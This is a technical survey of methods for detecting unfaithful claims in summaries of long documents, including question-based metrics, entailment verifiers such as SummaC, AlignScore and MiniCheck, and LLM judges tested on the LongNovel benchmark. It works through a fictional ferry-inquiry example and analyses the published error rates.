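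On the test data, QAFactEval scored 0.778, compared with 0.682 for QuestEval and 0.757 for the best entailment model without further tuning. It can still miss answers that are in the source. For example, it classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, although the article was about the band Twisted Sister and its two shows. The older systems remain in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a paper on summarisation in less-resourced languages, describes both QAGS and QuestEval.

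### Errors that spread through the questions

A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but it may point to the wrong phrase. Suppose the summary contains the sentence "After Osei refused to sail, Lindqvist reported a leak." A model might turn this into "Who reported a leak after Osei refused to sail?" The inquiry report contains no answer to this question, so the program flags "Lindqvist", even though it is the only correct part of the sentence.

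Kamoi and colleagues found that questions generated from a summary often copy its errors. In one set of BBC summaries with errors, 93 percent of QAFactEval's questions copied wording that annotators had marked as unsupported by the article. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the system correctly passed 93 percent of faithful phrases when the question contained no unsupported wording, but only 65 percent when it did. Looking up each word of the summary in the article located errors better than QuestEval or QAFactEval on all three of their test sets.

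Shorter questions copy fewer errors from the summary but can be too vague. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the source article also names Norfolk and Lincolnshire. This problem should get worse with longer documents. A 300-page inquiry report may describe dozens of warnings where an article describes one, so a correct answer from the source can easily differ from a correct answer from the summary.

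Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, but questions of any one length did no better than automatically generated ones. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but doing so requires knowing in advance which phrases are wrong.

They also found that 25 to 29 percent of the wrong words were outside names and noun phrases, so these words are never the answer to a question. In B, the wrong word is the verb "refused", which can make a question unanswerable only if the question contains it.

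Writing each question from a single claim should limit the harm from errors copied into the question. Any such error then belongs to the claim being tested, and a reviewer only needs to know which claim to check. This works less well if the extractor has added context to the claim from elsewhere in the summary, as in "Lindqvist reported a leak [after Osei refused to sail]".

Kamoi and colleagues go further, recommending entailment models instead. They argue that a question long enough to be clear contains nearly the whole sentence, so answering it is already a weak entailment test. The same is true of "Did Osei refuse to sail?", which avoids the presupposition by asking whether the claim is true. Lamsiyah and colleagues, however, call question-based metrics the most effective tools for assessing factual consistency. These views are partly compatible, because Kamoi and colleagues mainly criticize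 the metrics' ability to locate errors, and a metric can judge whole summaries fairly well without locating errors.

### Large language models as questioners

In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the specialised models with a single large language model. They prompted it to write 4 to 10 questions about the key information in the summary, with answers, using "how" and "why" as well as "who" and "when". In a separate prompt, they gave it the questions and the source document, and told it to answer using only the document and return "UNANSWERABLE" if the information wasn't there.

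The program gives each pair of answers a similarity *s* between 0 and 1 and counts it as zero unless it exceeds 0.6:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ × [*s*ᵢ > 0.6].

If five questions give similarities of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the last two fall below the threshold, so they count as 0 and go on a list of errors. The score is 2.8 / 5 = 0.56. If similarity is measured by shared words, the program can flag a correct answer, since "Lindqvist" and "chief engineer Lindqvist" score only 0.50. It can also pass a wrong one, since "chief engineer Lindqvist" and "chief engineer Dahl" score 0.67.

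Nguyen and colleagues tried two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and three ways of comparing answers. They compared the results with human ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. The table covers their two sets of long documents and includes two other question-based measures, SummaQA and QAEval.

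| Method | arXiv papers | Government reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LongSumEval, larger model | 0.182 to 0.485 | 0.030 to 0.273 |
| LongSumEval, smaller model | 0.303 to 0.333 | −0.333 to −0.061 |
| QuestEval | 0.273 | −0.182 |
| SummaQA | 0.333 | −0.091 |
| QAEval, better version | 0.030 | 0.303 |

These figures rest on very few data points. Each set contains summaries of 17 documents by 12 systems, and every value in the table is, to within rounding, a multiple of 2/66, as a ranking of 12 systems would produce, since they form 66 pairs. LongSumEval's 0.485 would mean it ordered 49 pairs correctly and 17 wrongly, compared with 42 and 24 for QuestEval. A random ranking of 12 systems would score between about −0.43 and 0.43 about 95 percent of the time. The best result on arXiv papers is just outside that range, and all the results on government reports are within it.

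As with CHI, the method could rank systems well and still miss Inspector Marsh, because the errors it misses partly average out over 17 documents.

The sources are also shorter than they appear, because the word counts that Nguyen and colleagues list are almost certainly character counts. They list averages of about 27,000 words for both sets of documents and 2,658 words for the summaries of government reports. But Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), who produced those summaries in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, capped them at 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. Nguyen and colleagues also list an average of 105 words for the BBC summaries, which are one sentence long. At six characters per word, including the space, 27,000 characters is 4,500 words or 6,000 tokens, which fits the average of more than 6,000 tokens that Koh and colleagues report for the sources. The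 inquiry report is about twenty times as long as these sources.

Koh and colleagues tested FEQA on the same summaries, scoring each one separately, and found no significant correlation with human judgements (0.06 on arXiv papers and −0.08 on government reports). The full documents were too long for FEQA's question-answering model, so they gave it selected sentences. A question about a faithful claim could look unanswerable if the claim was based on any other sentence. With a question-answering model suited to scientific text, the correlation on arXiv papers rose to 0.22.

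Current models can read far more text at once, but they still have to recognise when an answer is missing. Nguyen and colleagues had three people check the larger model's answers. The answers it gave were consistent with the text 99 percent of the time, but in 12.5 percent of the cases where it replied that there was no answer, the text contained the information. These missed answers cause false alarms about faithful claims, and they are probably more common when the answer could be anywhere in 120,000 tokens.

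### Claims that no question reaches

A detector can't catch a fabrication that none of its questions cover. If a summary has 20 claims and 8 questions each cover a different one, chosen at random, the chance that they cover a given fabrication is 8/20, or 40 percent. LongSumEval's maximum of 10 questions would raise that only to 50 percent. If there are two fabrications, the chance that 8 questions cover both is (8/20) × (7/19), or about 15 percent. With 8 questions, an answering model that catches 80 percent of the fabrications they cover would catch 32 percent of all fabrications.

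The choice of questions isn't really random, because the prompt specifies key information, not trivial details. An invented inspector who warned the operator might be prominent enough to be covered by a question, but an invented remark in the middle of a paragraph probably wouldn't be. When people checked LongSumEval's question sets, only 60 percent of the sets covered all the key aspects that a summary should address.

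Asking more questions doesn't necessarily cover more of a summary. QAGS takes its 20 questions from only 10 phrases, so several may be rewordings of the same question. Its correlation on CNN and Daily Mail summaries still rose from 0.42 with 5 questions to 0.58 with 50. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, got their most consistent results with 5 to 7 questions per summary. That may be enough to rank systems, but it leaves most claims in a 20-claim summary unchecked.

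The remedy is to write at least one question for every claim. If all the questions go into one prompt with the source, as in LongSumEval, asking 20 questions instead of 8 adds only a few hundred tokens to a prompt of 120,000, nearly all of which is the source. Asking each question separately means processing the source 20 times instead of 8. Answering from retrieved passages takes much less computation, but "unanswerable" may then mean only that the search missed the right page.

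One question may not be enough for a claim with several parts, as D shows. Asking three questions per claim would test more details but also create more false alarms. Suppose the program wrongly reports a mismatch on 5 percent of the questions about faithful claims. With 18 faithful claims, one question each produces 0.9 false alarms on average. If the program asks three questions about each claim and flags the claim when any of them shows a mismatch, the average is 18 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 2.6.

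### An error with its correction

This method gives a reviewer an error report containing the question, the summary's answer and the source's answer. For C, these are "Who ordered Osei to sail?", "Engineer Lindqvist" and "a manager". Seeing both answers also makes some false alarms easy to dismiss. For E, a reviewer who knows that Lindqvist is the chief engineer can see that the answers agree.

Nguyen and colleagues feed these reports back to the model so that it can revise the summary. Among summaries that started with low consistency scores, the average rose by 28 to 47 percent, depending on the dataset. But the same model and measure produced the scores before and after, and a group chosen for its low scores would probably score somewhat higher the second time anyway. When they revised arXiv summaries regardless of their initial scores, average consistency fell from 0.778 to 0.732, possibly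 because the revisions also added missing content. It seems safer to have a person confirm each correction before the model applies it.

The report is less helpful for a fabricated event. The entry for B contains "Who refused to sail?", "Captain Osei" and "unanswerable", so the reviewer knows what to look for but not which page to open.

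## Testing claims with entailment models

An entailment model, or NLI verifier, tests a whole claim against a passage. It can reject "Captain Osei refused to sail" because the passage doesn't support "refused", an error that question-based checks often miss. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1: P(E) that the passage entails the claim, P(C) that it contradicts the claim, and P(N) that it does neither (neutral).

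The table gives the likely output for each claim about the ferry when the verifier reads the most relevant passage of the inquiry report.

| Claim | Most relevant passage | Likely output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (fabricated person) | A harbour pilot warned the operator | Neutral |
| B (fabricated event) | Osei discussed the weather with a manager | Neutral |
| C (distortion) | A manager ordered Osei to sail | Contradiction |
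| D (true but unsupported) | The ferry left Bergen | Neutral |
| E (faithful) | Lindqvist reported a leak | Neutral |

An entailment model usually labels a fabrication neutral against every passage, because writers rarely deny things that never happened. Nobody writing up the inquiry had a reason to say that Inspector Marsh doesn't exist or that Osei raised no objection. A detector that looks only for contradictions therefore catches C but misses A and B. To catch A and B, it has to flag every claim that no passage entails. It will then also flag E, because no single passage mentions both the leak and Lindqvist's job.

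*MiniCheck* treats both neutral and contradicted claims as unsupported. On news summaries, the choice of label seems to matter less. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained versions of their detector on different labels, and balanced accuracy was 0.744 with entailment alone and 0.725 with contradiction alone. This may be because many errors in those summaries contradicted a plain statement in a short article.

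### How SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck differ

Early attempts gave an NLI model the whole article and the whole summary at once, and one of them did barely better than guessing. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the model assigned a probability of entailment, P(E), of 0.91 to a summary whose last sentence had no support. These models had been trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, so SummaC compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. It keeps the highest P(E) for each summary sentence. In the example, these were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low value shows that the last sentence is the unsupported one. The score for the whole summary is the average of the three, 0.67.

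The average entailment score is much less useful for a longer summary, because one low score has little effect on it. If 19 sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.93. Keeping the separate scores makes it easier to find a fabricated person such as Inspector Marsh.

Comparing a claim with single sentences can also miss its support, which often spans several. AlignScore compares each summary sentence with longer chunks of the document. Like SummaC, it takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) explains that the chunks are necessary because RoBERTa, the language model AlignScore builds on, reads at most 512 tokens at a time. AlignScore's training data comes from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, according to *Less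 is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024).

MiniCheck uses far less training data, but its developers designed the data so that checking a claim requires combining sentences. They had GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts and GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and a second version with one left out. For claim E, the pair could be "Lindqvist reported a leak" and "Lindqvist was the chief engineer". Without the second sentence, the document no longer supports the claim. However, 53 percent of the documents with a missing sentence still supported the claim, so the developers discarded them.

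A second method started from real news articles and removed one sentence at a time. Without either kind of synthetic data, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy fell from 0.747 to 0.599. But the synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words, so the model learned to combine sentences a few lines apart. It can't combine two passages 200 pages apart if they never appear in the same chunk.

| | SummaC, basic version | AlignScore | MiniCheck, main version |
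| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of a chunk | 1 sentence | About 350 words | About 500 words |
| Chunks in the inquiry report | 4,800 | 257 | 180 |
| Training examples | 371,000 | 4.7 million | 35,000 |
| Parameters | 60 million | 355 million | 770 million |
| Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 0.679 | 0.704 | 0.747 |

The chunk counts assume 90,000 words and 25 tokens per sentence. Descriptions of AlignScore usually give its chunk size as 350 tokens, but *MiniCheck* explains that the program counts words separated by spaces. The inquiry report therefore has 257 chunks here instead of 343.

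LLM-AggreFact contains about 13,000 human-labelled claims, and GPT-4 scored 0.753 on it. The MiniCheck paper ran SummaC on paragraphs for this test because most of the claims depend on several sentences. The average document length in LLM-AggreFact's ten datasets ranges from 100 to about 1,840 words, so the results don't show what happens when a verifier has to search hundreds of chunks.

### The cost of taking the highest score

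All three verifiers accept a claim if its best chunk scores above a threshold. A single mistaken chunk is therefore enough to approve a fabrication. If each of *n* chunks wrongly supports a false claim with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of false support is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chunks | False support if *p* = 1% | False support if *p* = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
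| 180 | 84% | 16% |
| 257 | 92% | 23% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |
| 4,800 | Almost 100% | 99% |

A verifier that wrongly finds support for a fabricated claim in one chunk out of a hundred would catch 90 percent of fabrications when checking a long news article with 10 chunks, but only 2 percent when checking a book with 400. Even if it accepted every faithful claim, its balanced accuracy on the book could not exceed 0.51. To accept fewer than 10 percent of fabrications when checking the book, it would need an error rate of at most about 1 in 3,800 chunks.

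Real mistakes aren't independent, because some false claims resemble many passages and others resemble none. Suppose one false claim in ten is wrongly marked as supported by 10 percent of chunks, and the other nine by none. The average error rate per chunk is still 1 percent. With 400 chunks, the vulnerable claim will almost certainly be marked as supported at least once, so the overall error rate is 10 percent, compared with 98 percent if mistakes were independent. A chunk-level error rate measured on short documents is therefore not enough to predict performance on a book. The claims most at risk are probably those like B, about a real person doing something close to what that person really did.

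### Ways to limit false support

Retrieving a few chunks first gives the verifier fewer chances to make a mistake. With 15 chunks and *p* at 1 percent, the chance of false support falls to 14 percent. But retrieval selects the passages that most resemble the claim, which the verifier is also most likely to mistake for support. If *p* is 5 percent among them, the chance of false support is 54 percent. Retrieval can also miss the evidence for a faithful claim, making the claim look fabricated.

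Another option is to average the *k* highest scores instead of using only the highest. Suppose chunks score close to either 0 or 1, the threshold is 0.5 and *k* is 3. A false claim then passes only if at least two chunks wrongly support it. With 400 chunks and independent mistakes, averaging lowers the chance that a false claim passes from 33 to 6 percent if each chunk has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly supporting it, but only from 98 to 91 percent if that chance is 1 percent. Averaging also rejects any faithful claim that only one chunk supports, which may include important facts that a book mentions once, unless the chunks overlap enough for the passage to appear in two of them.

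Averaging over the entire source lowers accuracy because most sentences have nothing to do with the claim. When Laban and colleagues replaced the highest score with the mean over all source sentences, balanced accuracy fell from 0.721 to 0.628. They also found the highest score too sensitive to outliers, so SummaC's second version is a compromise that counts the source sentences in each of 50 score bands and learns a weight for each band. This raised balanced accuracy to 0.744.

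The learned weights may not suit a book. Laban and colleagues trained them on news articles, and the inquiry report would put about 150 times as many sentences into the bands as a typical article of 33 sentences. Even on the fairly short documents in LLM-AggreFact, the learned version scored 0.621 and the basic one 0.679. The learned version's score rose to 0.713 when the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each dataset.

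*MiniCheck* reports that most verifiers give scores near the ends of their range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. A stricter threshold, which seems the simplest remedy, would have to be very close to 1, and setting it requires data. At an error rate of 1 in 3,800, seeing ten mistakes takes about 38,000 comparisons, or 95 known false claims checked against 400 chunks each.

Larger chunks mean fewer comparisons. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later and larger version of MiniCheck, needs only four chunks for the inquiry report. But a verifier may well make more mistakes per chunk when the chunks are each as long as a short book.

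### Harmless rewrites and wider windows

A fixed threshold is hard to apply to a score that changes with a summary's wording. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six measures for this problem: SummaC's two versions, AlignScore, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval frames evaluation as answering questions about the summary.

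The sources were science fiction stories averaging 5,200 tokens, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights averaging 14,357, and sets of computer science papers averaging 16,341. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways intended to keep its meaning: paraphrasing, simplifying sentences, swapping in synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, adding equivalent negations, tightening the text, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. A stable measure should give the rewritten summary nearly the same score as the original.

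Rewriting sentences with negation lowered scores the most. "Osei did not agree to sail" means much the same as "Osei refused to sail", but such rewrites lowered MiniCheck's average score on the legal summaries from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. Both measures also fell sharply on the other two datasets. They were fairly stable on the other kinds of rewrite, but AlignScore dropped from 0.52 to 0.38 on the legal summaries after paraphrasing alone. Nobody checked by hand that GPT-4o's rewrites preserved the meaning, so some of the drops may be justified, especially for negations.

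The researchers also varied how much source text they gave each measure. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences, added neighbouring sentences on each side, and kept the highest score. The table shows average scores for the original legal summaries.

| Measure | Retrieved sentence alone | One neighbour on each side | Two neighbours on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
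| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SummaC, basic version | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 with a wider window, although the summaries and sources were the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the same summary could fail with one window and pass with another. The wider window probably supplied missing context for faithful sentences, but it also gave the verifier more text in which to find false support. The data don't show how much each effect contributed to the increase.

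This experiment tests the measures' stability but doesn't show how well they detect errors, because the summaries have no error labels. A program that gave every summary 0.7 would appear perfectly stable. AlignScore averaged only 0.24 on the expert-written summaries of science fiction stories, even with the widest window. If those summaries are mostly faithful, a threshold of 0.5 would produce many false alarms.

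Mujahid and colleagues also found that most measures gave lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of a story or judgment. Such sentences often condense a long stretch of the source, so no short passage entails them. Book summaries contain many sentences like this.

### Weighing support against contradiction

HallDetect, the system by Oukelmoun and colleagues, uses contradictions as well as support. For each claim *c*, it finds the chunk with the highest P(E) and, separately, the chunk with the highest P(C). The score is

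score(*c*) = highest P(E) − highest P(C).

In one worked example with illustrative numbers, a summary has Mayor Ortiz opposing a light-rail extension that the mayor supported. The highest entailment probability, P(E), is 0.18 and the highest contradiction probability, P(C), is 0.86. Subtracting P(C) from P(E) gives a score of −0.68. The summary also invents underground parking at the new stations, and for that claim the values are 0.06 and 0.21, giving a score of −0.15.

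HallDetect then combines the claim scores into one hallucination score for the summary:

1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/*n*).

If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is 1. Otherwise, it is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. The system flags the summary if the hallucination score is at least 0.5. This works well for distortions, which tend to score far below zero, but it can miss fabrications, whose scores are close to zero and could fall on either side. Suppose nine faithful claims score 0.9 each and an invented one scores 0.05. The hallucination score is 1 − (0.9⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10) = 0.33, so the summary passes. The invented claim would have to score below about 0.003 to trigger a flag. Requiring a minimum entailment probability, P(E), for every claim would avoid this.

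In the main test, on summaries of short news articles, HallDetect's recall was between 0.96 and 1.00 and its precision between 0.58 and 0.64, depending on which model extracted the claims. The same verifier, given the whole article and the whole summary at once, had a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.83. On dialogue summaries, almost four in five of HallDetect's flags were wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment.

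With HallDetect's cap of 31 chunks, even the smallest chunks of the inquiry report would hold 7,500 tokens. The published settings truncate any input too long for the verifier. If the limit is 512 tokens, as for RoBERTa, the verifier would process only the beginning of each chunk. The larger chunks all begin where one of the 16 smallest does, so the verifier would process at most 16 × 512 = 8,192 different tokens, or about 7 percent of the inquiry report. The settings also limit the system to 10 claims, so half of a 20-claim summary would go unchecked. Both limits are easy to change, but the published results wouldn't apply to the changed system.

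### Scoring triples with an entailment model

Enoki, a program developed by Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (*ENOKI*, 2026), splits each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object before testing them. It adds detail to the triples in small steps. In their example, enoki is a mushroom cultivated in China according to the source, but an answer has "northern China". The triple (Enoki, cultivated in, China) passes and (Enoki, cultivated in, northern China) fails, so the program marks only the added word "northern". This would suit claim D, where the source supports "Bergen" but not "Norway's second-largest city".

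Enoki uses an NLI verifier to score each triple against every chunk and keeps the highest entailment probability. It treats both neutral and contradiction verdicts as hallucinations, so it can in principle catch an event that the source never mentions.

On HalluEntity, a test set with labels for individual phrases, Enoki had an AUROC of 0.80 when a large language model extracted the triples and 0.76 when fixed grammatical rules did. Prompting GPT-5.2 to mark the hallucinations directly gave 0.78. Extracting triples with rules instead of a language model takes much less computation and is only slightly less accurate.

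These tests used answers to questions. The source texts in HalluEntity average about 14,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, and the inquiry report is about 40 times as long. Because Enoki uses the highest score, it has the same risk of false support. Its training data averages almost seven triples per sentence, so a 20-sentence summary would produce about 135 triples to check against every chunk.

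### Real errors in summaries of longer documents

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, measured detection directly on four collections of human-labeled machine summaries. The sources include scientific papers, government reports, US bills, meetings and stories, with average lengths from about 1,000 to 7,500 words. The table gives balanced accuracy on single sentences. Its second column shows results for Ramprasad and colleagues' dataset of bills and medical papers.

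| Verifier | DiverSumm | Ramprasad | LongEval | UniSumEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| MiniCheck, main version | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The two small verifiers did clearly better than chance, but the larger models beat them on three of the four sets. Metropolitansky and Larson tested AlignScore and a MiniCheck model on whole books, which none of the four sets contains.

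Two of the collections also have labels for the type of error. The category closest to fabrication is the "out-of-article" error, which is content that can't be verified from the source. AlignScore caught 97.9 percent of these errors in DiverSumm but only 42.5 percent in UniSumEval. These recall figures don't show how many of its flags were correct.

| AlignScore | DiverSumm | UniSumEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
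| Sentences | 3,143 | 5,299 |
| Unfaithful sentences | 320 | 392 |
| Sentences flagged | 1,388 | 904 |
| Correct flags | 249 | 154 |
| Recall on unfaithful sentences | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Precision on unfaithful sentences | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The 97.9 percent is less impressive because AlignScore flagged 44 percent of all the sentences in DiverSumm. A reviewer would have had to read more than five flagged sentences for each real error. In UniSumEval, AlignScore flagged only 17 percent of sentences and missed most of the errors, with almost the same precision.

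The summaries in DiverSumm also come from older, specialised models, while UniSumEval includes summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Some errors in the newer summaries are subtle. One summary introduces "Starrett Blade, a space pirate", but in the story Blade hunts pirates and has been captured by one. AlignScore and both MiniCheck models missed this distortion. Another "out-of-article" error is a sentence about a story's themes, which an annotator could reasonably have accepted.

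AlignScore's and MiniCheck's scores correlated with human ratings of the UniSumEval summaries by older models (0.40 and 0.24), but not meaningfully with ratings of the summaries by commercial models (−0.04 and −0.02). Part of the drop may be because better summaries contain fewer errors, which leaves less variation to predict. GPT-4o's correlation also fell, from 0.54 to 0.02, so the problem isn't limited to small verifiers.

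### The case for small verifiers

Small verifiers are very cheap to run. Checking all of LLM-AggreFact, which contains about 7.4 million words when documents are counted once for each claim, cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices. Checking 20 claims against every chunk of the inquiry report means reading 1.8 million words. If cost rises in proportion to the number of words, that would cost about $0.06 with MiniCheck and $26 with GPT-4. Current language models have different prices, but scanning a whole book for every claim is affordable with a small verifier.

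Verifiers that users can download also make results easier to reproduce. Someone who keeps a copy of the verifier and its settings can repeat a check years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts online. MiniCheck gives no explanation of its verdict, but the program can show the reviewer the chunk that gave the highest P(E). That chunk is often from the right page if the claim is faithful, but if the claim is fabricated, the chunk at best resembles it without supporting it.

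Finally, a small verifier can check a confidential case file on an ordinary desktop computer, without sending it to anyone. HallDetect's verifier has 435 million parameters and needs less than 1 GB of graphics memory. Small models are also practical to adapt. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) did this for Russian, keeping the chunks of about 350 tokens and the use of the highest score.

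## Using a language model as judge of the whole text

An LLM judge that can read the whole source could in principle get all five ferry claims right. It can connect Lindqvist's report of a leak with her job title 200 pages earlier, and it can reject the claimed refusal after reading every page about Osei. But the result depends on how reliably the model reads 120,000 tokens and on the instructions in the prompt.

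### Choices in the prompt

A judge can check the summary as a whole or one claim at a time. Checking the whole summary in one call takes far less computation, but a single verdict on a summary of a book is of little use because the reviewer needs to know which claim is wrong. Nearly every summary in *FABLES* contained an error, so a judge that always answered "unfaithful" would have been right 97 percent of the time.

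The prompt for NoCha in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* is a good template for checking single claims. It contains the text and one statement, with an instruction to answer "TRUE" only if the entire statement is true according to the text. Putting all the claims in one prompt, numbered, and asking for a verdict and a quotation for each takes less compute, but the model may then check each claim less carefully.

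A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it. The NoCha prompt therefore asks for an explanation of at most one paragraph before the answer. The standard prompt in *LongNovel* asks for the score first if the summary passes and the reason first if it fails, so a model that follows the instructions has to choose the verdict before it writes anything.

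The judge can return a label or a score. *LongNovel* uses a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 or more counts as faithful. A 3 means the facts are right overall but the summary generalises, changes the tone or simplifies a cause, and a 2 means it contains obvious errors. A summary with 19 good claims and one about an invented inspector could plausibly get a 2 or a 3. A yes-or-no label for each claim avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues show how to turn a label into a score, for users who want an adjustable threshold. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to writing "1" and "0" at the point where the label goes.

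The summary should probably come after the source in the judge's prompt. When *LongNovel* put the summary first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.400 on 64,000-token sources and from 0.670 to 0.480 on 100,000-token sources. GPT-5.2-chat lost only 0.03 at both lengths, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did better with the summary first. Putting the source first also lets a provider reuse the processed source from one claim to the next.

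### How LongNovel was built

*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, tests judges on 600 summaries of long stretches of fiction. The sources are about 16,000 tokens long for 200 of the summaries, 32,000 for another 200, 64,000 for 100 and 100,000 for the remaining 100. The Chinese sources come from recent novels and the English ones from BookSum, a collection of classic books with summaries. Half of the summaries for each source length are unfaithful.

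The summaries have three origins:

| Origin | Number | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written chapter summaries, joined and shortened by Gemini 3 Pro | 212 | Faithful |
| Human-written summaries with errors planted by a model | 156 | Unfaithful |
| Summaries by GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 232 | Decided by other models |

For the third group, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every summary and gave reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision. If every summary in the first two groups has the label given in the table, 144 of these 232 summaries are unfaithful and 88 are faithful.

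There are eight types of planted error. Five misreport an entity, a number, a relationship, the outcome or nature of an event, or the order of events. The sixth turns a statement into its opposite, and the seventh invents or reverses a cause. The eighth, event fabrication, adds a sentence that continues an event beyond what the novel describes or repeats an earlier event as if it were new. This type also includes invented thoughts and feelings.

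Two researchers validated 204 of the 600 summaries, with an agreement of 0.902 on whether a summary was unfaithful. They compared each unfaithful summary with a faithful counterpart, which is easier than judging one alone. The remaining labels depend on the models' verdicts and on the assumption that shortening the human-written summaries introduced no new errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote some of the planted errors and was later tested on finding them.

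### Accuracy from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens

The table gives balanced accuracy at each length when the summary follows the source and the model is not asked to reason step by step. The last two columns give recall on the 100,000-token sources.

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 | Recall, unfaithful | Recall, faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
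| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

*LongNovel* describes a downward trend as sources get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash's score rose from 0.785 to 0.830. GPT-5.2-chat did best at 64,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.58 to 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2-chat and 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude's drop of 0.085 between the shortest and longest sources has an uncertainty of about 0.11 either way, so it could be due to chance. The gap of 0.16 between Claude and DeepSeek-v4-flash on the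 longest sources is harder to attribute to chance. In this range of lengths, the choice of judge seems to matter more than the length of the source.

As the sources get longer from column to column, the target length for the shortened human-written summaries also rises, from 900 words for the shortest sources to 1,500 for the longest. A judge of the longest sources therefore has more statements to check, which may explain some of the decline.

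Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors. DeepSeek-v3 caught 58 percent of unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens but only 36 percent at 100,000, while it passed nearly all the faithful ones. DeepSeek-r1 changed in much the same way. GPT-5.2-chat caught as many unfaithful summaries at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000, but the share of faithful summaries it wrongly flagged rose from 20 to 30 percent. For someone checking the inquiry report, the extra false alarms take time to review, whereas a judge that flags almost nothing gives false reassurance.

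Some results are below chance because *LongNovel* counts a reply without a valid score as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on the two longest sets, where it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it was given. The same rule may explain much of MiniCheck's result. MiniCheck is designed to test one claim at a time, so a low score for judging a 1,500-word summary doesn't show how well it works when used as intended.

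A judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the right error, or all of them. *LongNovel* therefore checked whether the judge's stated reasons matched the known errors. GPT-5.2-chat found 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the errors in the order of events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on misreported events, at 79 percent. Errors of time and cause were the hardest for all the judges, probably because every part of such a claim is in the source and only the connection is wrong. This weakness matters for inquiry reports, which are largely about the order and causes of events.

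All of these judges are older and weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer judges would probably score higher, but the published tests of them cover other tasks or much shorter texts. The results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes judges make than of how many a current model would make.

### Asking for reasoning first

Step-by-step reasoning helped some judges and hurt others.

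| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.025 | +0.050 | −0.010 | +0.080 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
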